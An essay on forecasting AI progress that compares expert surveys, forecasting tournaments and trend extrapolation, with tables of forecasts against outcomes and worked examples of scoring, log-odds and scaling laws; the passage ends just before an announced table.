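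In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for example, the median respondent put a 10% chance of automating all occupations 50 years away, a 50% chance 100 years away and a 90% chance 200 years away. But the averaged curve from that survey reached 10% before 2037, only about 20 years after the survey. Some of the difference may come from the respondents who answered in the other format. Most of it probably comes from averaging, which gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early years. If a fifth of respondents give a 50% chance and the rest give zero, the average is 10% and the median is zero.

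In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski examined the judgements behind fitting the curves and combining them. He also preferred to report the answers about tasks and occupations together. The 50% chance by 2047 is based on the answers about tasks alone. Combining both sets of answers from the same respondents gives a 20% chance by 2048.

A larger sample does not solve these problems. The 2023 survey had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because it had almost four times as many respondents, and Grace and colleagues warn that the individual forecasts had not converged. The survey measures researchers' average opinion quite precisely, but that average could still be far from the truth.

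### Four surveys, each with an earlier date

| Survey held | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059 and moved it by a year after small changes to its code and data cleaning.)

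The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Almost all of the change came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The forecast date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion from this change.

A forecast that already accounts for the available evidence should not keep moving in one direction. If anything, it should drift slightly later, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates. Three revisions, one of them tiny, are too few to establish a pattern, but their direction suggests that respondents had been giving too little weight to fast progress. The founders of AI made the opposite error, and Good had to move his dates later.

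The size of the 2023 revision is also a reason to doubt the forecasts. Researchers presumably knew about the general trend in neural networks in 2022, yet after a year with a popular chatbot and GPT-4 they shortened the expected wait by a third. People who had thought the question through would have needed more evidence to change their forecasts so much, unless the chatbots really were that surprising to them.

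### How the question is put

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was by fixed years reached a 50% chance after 34 years, in 2057. Those who were asked when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities put the 50% point after 17 years, in 2040. The two groups were randomly chosen from the same population, and the gap between their answers is larger than the thirteen-year shift between surveys that made the news. All the AI Impacts surveys have shown this effect in the same direction.

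Nobody knows which format gives the better answer, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. The years in the question may act as a hint. People who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take them for the reasonable range and spread their probabilities across it, while people who have to name a year start from their own idea of one. Whatever the cause, the trend toward shorter forecasts remains, because even the slower format gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the 37 years that both formats together gave in 2022.

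The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The 2024 respondents put the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years after HLMI. If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, summarized the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". No individual needs to have contradicted themselves, since random groups answered the two questions, but the two combined forecasts cannot both be right.

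Grace and colleagues think that, besides seeing different preambles, respondents may have interpreted the questions differently. Some may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions were to consider only whether it would be possible. Before the question on occupations, respondents also had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) could be automated, and then name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated.

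Thinking of an occupation that is hard to automate would make almost anyone push their date back. Respondents most often chose their own kind of work. Of the written answers, 91 were in computer and mathematical occupations, 77 in the sciences and 56 in healthcare. Programming has since been one of the jobs that AI systems took on fastest, so this was a poor guess about the order of automation, even if no occupation in the category has disappeared.

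The date for all occupations also changes more from one survey to the next. It fell by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, which is twice the forecast wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey. Dates that move this much probably don't reflect settled beliefs. Respondents seem to form an answer when they read the question, from whatever it brings to mind, and they have about 15 minutes for the whole survey.

Testing the questions has not solved the problem. Grace's team asks volunteers to think aloud while they take a draft of the survey, then rewrites what they misunderstand. In 2023 the team asked how much slower progress would have been if the field had had half as much of some input, such as funding or cheaper computing. It received far more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than it expected, and suspects that people misread the question.

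Even a respondent whose date shifts by 17 years with the format of the question can be sure that HLMI is more likely to arrive this century than this year. The surveys support claims at about that level of detail, and the claim that opinion has moved towards earlier dates, but not a choice between 2042 and 2050.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. These test the forecasts better than HLMI does because AI can already do some of them. About 250 respondents estimated when each task would become feasible. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

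That definition makes it much easier to see that a forecast date was too late than that it was too early. A public demonstration before the date proves that the task was feasible sooner than forecast. If the date passes without a demonstration, the forecasters may have been too optimistic, or the laboratories may not have tried the task. People can therefore spend years defending a date that was too early by arguing that somebody could have done the task.

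The best-known answers from 2016 include 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2027 for driving a truck. The translation and essay forecasts count as hits, although chatbots could write a passable school essay by early 2023, about three years early. The essay result is debatable because the survey's essay had to earn high grades in a history class and get past plagiarism detectors. A chatbot's essay is not copied and passes an ordinary plagiarism check, but a teacher who uses software to detect machine-written text might still reject it.

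The 2027 forecast for truck driving is harder to judge. Driverless trucks already carry freight on some routes, but the survey's standard requires machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers, and driving a few routes in good weather doesn't establish that. Forecasters could cite the same evidence to call the forecast right or wrong.

The respondents' forecasts for physical tasks were too early. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by around 2022, but the 2023 survey still listed laundry as a future task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, far less than the shift for HLMI.

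The 2023 respondents most overestimated the time AI would need in mathematics. They expected it to take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 met both milestones within three years.

A forecast whose median date is wrong by nineteen years can still be reasonable if it gave early success a decent chance. For journal-quality theorems, that chance can be roughly estimated from the median of 22 years. If the averaged curve had the simplest gamma form, with the same chance of success every year, it would put 9% on the first three years and have a Brier score of 0.83. If the curve started more slowly, with a shape parameter of 2, it would put only about 2% on those years and score 0.96. Both scores are poor, but the two mathematical milestones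 were reached together and for the same reason, so they should count as one mistake.

Other forecasts from 2023 look better. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so both are very probably feasible two years ahead of that date, which is consistent with a forecast of 50% or more. Respondents gave similar odds to AI producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. Whether that has happened depends on which listeners and which musician, and AI Impacts set no rule for choosing them.

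Another disputed milestone, producing a machine-learning paper, matters most for forecasts of everything else. In 2023, respondents expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality paper, and 12 before it could replicate one. Both forecasts look unreliable. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, if Lifland and colleagues are right, but that is different from doing the research alone, and people will disagree about what counts as high quality.

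Todd separately compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened up to October 2026 and found errors in the same general direction. AI experts did better than most other groups of forecasters but still underestimated the pace of progress.

### Who answers, and who is missing

When most of the invited researchers don't reply, those who do may differ from the rest. In 2023 Grace's team looked up details of many non-respondents. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date only slightly earlier, because that rate was only 16% below average.

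AI Impacts has mostly checked for a different bias, that people who fear AI are more likely to respond. Its strongest evidence against this bias is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of very capable machines gave the same median chance of a catastrophe as the full group. This is reassuring about the answers on risk, but it doesn't show whether the predicted dates are biased. Researchers who ignore the dangers of AI could still be more excited about its speed than those who didn't respond. Sarma and colleagues point out that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

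Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Grace's team finds respondents through their publications and, according to Portfolio, believes that these companies are publishing less and less at the six venues. A researcher who spent 2023 training a new model but was not allowed to publish a paper about it would not have been invited to the 2024 survey, despite having seen experimental results months before anyone outside the company.

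Their absence may matter because company and university researchers seem to think differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others from universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI could start improving itself and set off explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference across the field, but they suggest that a sample with more company researchers would give earlier dates. Portfolio notes a similar split between the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the heads of the leading companies, who expect much more progress.

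Company staff have reasons to talk up their own products, so it is fair to discount their forecasts, but recent results support only a small discount. In Todd's scoring, the heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and they overshot only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. A survey that could reach these companies' researchers would probably have been more accurate about the past two years than the one AI Impacts was able to run.

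Newer polls reach respondents faster but are much less rigorous. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a survey of 103 published AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

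The median answer in that poll is around 2030, twelve years before the HLMI date from the 2024 survey. Part of the difference must come from the two years of progress between the surveys, and part from the poll's definition of AGI, which requires an educated person's level at intellectual work but sets no condition on cost or physical tasks. The sample is too small, and too little is known about how Cybernews found it, to say how much each contributes. Despite the early median date, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

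## Forecasting tournaments

A survey pays every respondent the same, while a forecasting tournament rewards the most accurate entrants with money or a high place in a public ranking. Its organisers write questions with resolution rules, collect probabilities, and score them against the outcomes. Human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that an AI won for the first time in September 2026, shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Sharing the money this way encourages honest forecasts. If the winner took everything, entrants would benefit from exaggerating, because an extreme forecast would win the prize if it came true and earn no less than a sensible forecast that finished tenth if it failed.

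Organisers also pool the answers, usually by taking their average or median. Under the Brier score, averaging has a guaranteed benefit. If several people give probabilities pᵢ, their average is m, and the outcome is o, then

(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

The first term on the right is the average individual score, and the second measures how much people disagree. The pooled forecast therefore never scores worse than the average individual score. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 30% and 50%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.517, while the pooled forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The pooled score is still poor because all three forecasts were too low. Pooling cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares.

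### Why skill at geopolitics may not carry over

Several AI tournaments have recruited superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a geopolitical forecasting website. Their skill lasts from year to year. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

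But 300 days is short for questions about AI, many of which run for three years or more. Geopolitical forecasters also do well to start from the base rate and move away from it reluctantly, because most governments survive the year and most borders stay where they are. In AI, where training compute grows fivefold every year, benchmark scores hardly ever stay where they are, and few past cases are similar enough to supply a base rate. Some of the useful evidence is also technical, such as whether anyone could combine two recently published methods.

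Other parts of forecasting skill should apply to any subject, such as reading the resolution rule closely and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. AI researchers know the technology but have seldom practised either. We can't tell from theory alone whether they or practised forecasters should do better.

### Early questions with errors both ways

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, to be resolved in six months to more than six years. They covered benchmark records, computing hardware, the number of papers on particular topics, and economic quantities such as the market value of technology companies.

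The first analysis found weak evidence that forecasts of AI progress were too fast. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) covered all 64 of the site's AI questions that had resolved by then, commissioned or not. Of these, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If those forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. AI developments tend to arrive together, however, so the true probability was higher, and Dillon did not treat the result as conclusive.

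Forecasters were clearly overconfident about quantities. Only two of 16 numerical answers fell within the middle 50% of the crowd's probability distribution, where about eight should have fallen. A well-calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 attempts if the questions were independent. Eight answers showed faster or less safe progress than predicted, and eight showed slower or safer progress. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips, and on one question a team met the technical standard but did not submit its work to a journal, which the question's rules required.

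By June 2023, 69 of the 111 commissioned questions had resolved. For each one, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across its distributions, and over the whole set they were. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of papers, and these errors cancelled out.

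This could mean that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else, but Prieto doubted that the questions could show it. The hardware questions were partly about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training neural networks. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

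The accuracy was poor for a tournament with prize money. Metaculus scores numerical questions on a logarithmic scale. Higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% scored zero or below. Forecasts made further ahead did not score noticeably worse. A smaller series from 2019 and 2020, with a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts as forecasters, averaged 1.77 on its numerical questions, though the questions were different.

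### Fifty per cent on MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a more focused test. In August 2021 he paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site whose professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
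| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (classifying images altered to mislead the network) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the crowd forecast a top score of 52% on MATH for 2025, the best score was about 7%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who built the benchmark had found that scores rose only very slowly as models got larger. Steinhardt himself found the forecast surprisingly high, but Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, almost reached it three years early.

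Google published the Minerva result on the day the question resolved. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would have been far lower, and the forecast might even have looked slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps, a score taken on one date can depend heavily on luck. The forecasters' larger mistake was almost ruling out a jump by treating a score above 20% as extremely unlikely.

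Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had made too little effort. The prizes came to about $20 a question for each participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid a specialist forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. In that forecast, a score of 50% on MATH was near the 75th percentile for 2026.

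In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. He listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as training on more data or making models write out their steps, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, a good result for two forecasts. Metaculus users did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters expected 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published methods would give about 74%, and GPT-4 went on to score 86.4%.

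### Superforecasters against domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest comparison of superforecasters and experts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

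Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
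| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a logarithmic score of 3.8 and the experts 2.5. All four surprises came from the improvement of language models, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were nearly equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the average individual in either group was less accurate than two rules that need no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak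 evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on a question about nuclear weapons but useless on the MATH benchmark. The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of who understands AI. They do show that forecasters need a good reason to depart from a trend, since most departures made the forecasts less accurate.

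The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology can't explain both sets of errors. One likely difference is that a hydrogen plant takes several years to finance and build, whereas a new model can break a record on the day it comes out.

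Their forecasts of AI spending may turn out to be their worst. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The groups' figures are low because they expected spending to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives annual growth forecasts of 6% to 11% from superforecasters and 6% to 20% from experts, against Epoch's estimate of 34% to 91%. Starting from $60 million, eight years of growth at 20% gives about $260 million, while 91% gives more than $10 billion. Some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years.

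Discussion made this forecast worse. A reader of Planned Obsolescence noted from the tournament's full report that the experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after hearing the superforecasters' arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The experts included people who study catastrophic risks in general as well as AI specialists, and some may have deferred to colleagues who had earned their proven records on other subjects.

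Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of human extinction, so the short-term results don't indicate which camp is right about the long term. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, which leaves the definition to him. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

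### Enthusiasts forecasting one year ahead

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, asked a different group of 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. If belief in fast progress distorts judgement, this group should have overestimated progress in 2025.

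| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
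| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear miss on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, read the reasons some participants had written down and found that several expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts were seven points too high. Participants had sound reasons for expecting a score close to 90%, including that companies compete hard on this test, and Epoch AI was puzzled that no company reached it.

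Some of the forecasters' success on FrontierMath was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before that news and about 10% above it afterwards. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and Epoch AI, whose tests decided the forecasting question, later got at most 18.7% for the same model.

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was nearly a factor of two too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure, so the outdated number accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which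 was about 4.8 times, when many participants had written that they expected two or three.

The participants also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. A few expected job losses and fears about safety to push the figure above 5%. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but many participants had explicitly argued that AI would not give useful help to untrained people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

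About a third of the participants added ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and only 58% for revenue. The participants who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others and scored about the same.

### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run until 2028. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, and *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Panellists usually give a median and a range, and explain their reasoning in writing.

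The panel's first forecasts were outdated very quickly. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by then, but it passed 90% in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If spread evenly over the period, that chance would be about 4% for the first year, but OpenAI published its solution about a year after the question was asked. The 60% forecast still has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because the score does not reflect that the event happened fourteen years before the deadline.

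Experts disagreed strongly about the Millennium problems, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Across the questions that allowed the calculation, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total spread came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's profession made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This counts against the idea that a survey with more industry researchers would give much earlier dates, though only 20 of LEAP's industry members work for the five leading companies it lists.

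One LEAP result shows how easily a forecast of votes can be mistaken for a probability. The panel described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer without help. No single number could settle whether the scenario had come true, so the institute asked what share of panellists would choose it in 2030 as the closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist's 23% is a guess about other people's votes and has no fixed relation to the chance that the scenario comes true, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

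By spring 2026 the panel's expectations had risen. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters again forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and farming at level 9. Since the previous summer, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

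The panel also estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date would fall in the late 2050s.

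In the same survey, people forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Who came closest

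Todd drew much of his October 2026 comparison of forecasters from LEAP's questions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts and company leaders came closer, with experts still underestimating it and leaders slightly overestimating it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd himself had forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above every group's average, but the best model scored 53% a year before that date.

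Comparing forecasts in October 2026 favours the people who expected fast progress, because a forecast for the end of 2026 or for 2030 can prove too low as soon as a model passes it but can't prove too high until the date arrives. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may yet be too high. This selection effect can't explain the errors in forecasts whose dates had already passed, such as those for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, and it matters little for the mathematics forecasts because their errors are so large.

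The leaders' record also looks good partly because of which statements are counted. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not do so in every area. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and Todd agrees that they have been right.

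### Where the errors came from

Superforecasters tend to start from how things usually go, which explains part of the pattern. This worked well on questions about wars and treaties, but it also led them to give the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance and to predict single-digit growth in training costs. Because the field is so young, forecasters have to take a base rate from elsewhere, and most technologies improve more slowly than language models have. Using a base rate from a faster-improving technology also causes errors, which may be what happened with hydrogen and carbon capture.

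Some forecasting errors came from outdated starting figures rather than poor judgement. The AI Digest's revenue question is the clearest case, but some participants also reasoned about SWE-bench Verified from a score of 55% when o3 had already reached about 72%. A forecaster who applies the right growth rate to the previous summer's figure will still be several months behind, and in 2025 several months of revenue growth amounted to billions of dollars.

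The persuasion tournament stopped taking forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its participants had no chance to revise. Forecasters who could revise also fell behind. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a specialist in AI forecasting found that a mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks already seemed too conservative by early March. Todd traced his own slow forecasts to two mistakes in extending trends, and says that his forecasts improved after he corrected those mistakes at the end of 2025.

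Updating quickly has its own risk, as with the FrontierMath forecasts after o3. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst wrote that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was reasonable. It reached 40.7%. He attributed the miss partly to reading too much into one spectacular result. Nine months later, the score was 94%.

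## Extrapolating trends in benchmarks and task length

In the persuasion tournament, extending the current trend was more accurate than the average superforecaster or expert. To apply that rule to AI, a forecaster has to decide which quantity to extend, on what scale, and from which past data, and each decision can move the forecast by years.

### What scaling laws predict

The smoothest trend in the field is the fall in a language model's loss, or training error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. This is the same logarithmic score used to evaluate forecasts.

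In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell as a power of the amount of training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar power laws linking a language model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

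L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A later re-analysis of the same experiments changed the constants somewhat but not the smooth shape.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute. The predicted loss then falls to 1.81, which means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

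Companies rely on this regularity when they plan expensive training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model will prove theorems or repair software, and some abilities appear quite suddenly as the loss falls. The formula also leaves out the extra training used for reasoning models since 2024, which rewards correct answers rather than accurate guesses about the next fragment of text. Forecasts of abilities therefore usually extrapolate from measurements of the abilities themselves.

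### Extending a benchmark score

A benchmark score can't follow a straight line for long, because the line would soon pass 100%, so forecasters convert the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

The conversion comes from a simple model in which a neural network with ability a solves a problem of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). The log-odds of success are then a − d, so if ability rises at a steady rate, the log-odds do too. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its log-odds plotted over time form only a roughly straight line.

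Extrapolating FrontierMath scores can work well or badly, depending on the scale. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 3.52 in log-odds in about a year. Nine more months at that rate gives 91% for September 2026, close to the actual score of 94%. Extending the same two scores linearly in percentage points gives only 70%.

The starting point matters as much as the scale. If the trend starts from the 24% that o3 reached only weeks after the 2% figure, the gain over 2025 is 0.78 and the forecast for September 2026 drops to 55%. If it starts from Epoch AI's own measurement of 18.7% for o3, the forecast is 61%. The 91% forecast was accurate partly because its first point came just before a big jump, which a careful forecaster could have treated as a one-off.

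Todd had forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. That is a rise of 4.2 in log-odds, or about 1.1 a year, less than a third of the gain in 2025. This slow pace fits his later admission that he had been reading gains in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale.

Todd's other error was to split the difference between Epoch AI's old trend of 6 index points a year and its new one of 14. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to a doubling of the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability. Over two years, the old trend then implies 5-fold growth in task length, the new one 49-fold and the halfway trend 16-fold. If the new trend holds, the halfway forecast is too low by a factor of three. Todd says that he also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress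 would speed up further.

The rate of progress also differs between benchmarks, so a forecaster can't safely apply one benchmark's rate to another. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 gives four examples. The changes below are in log-odds, measured from the score when the survey opened.

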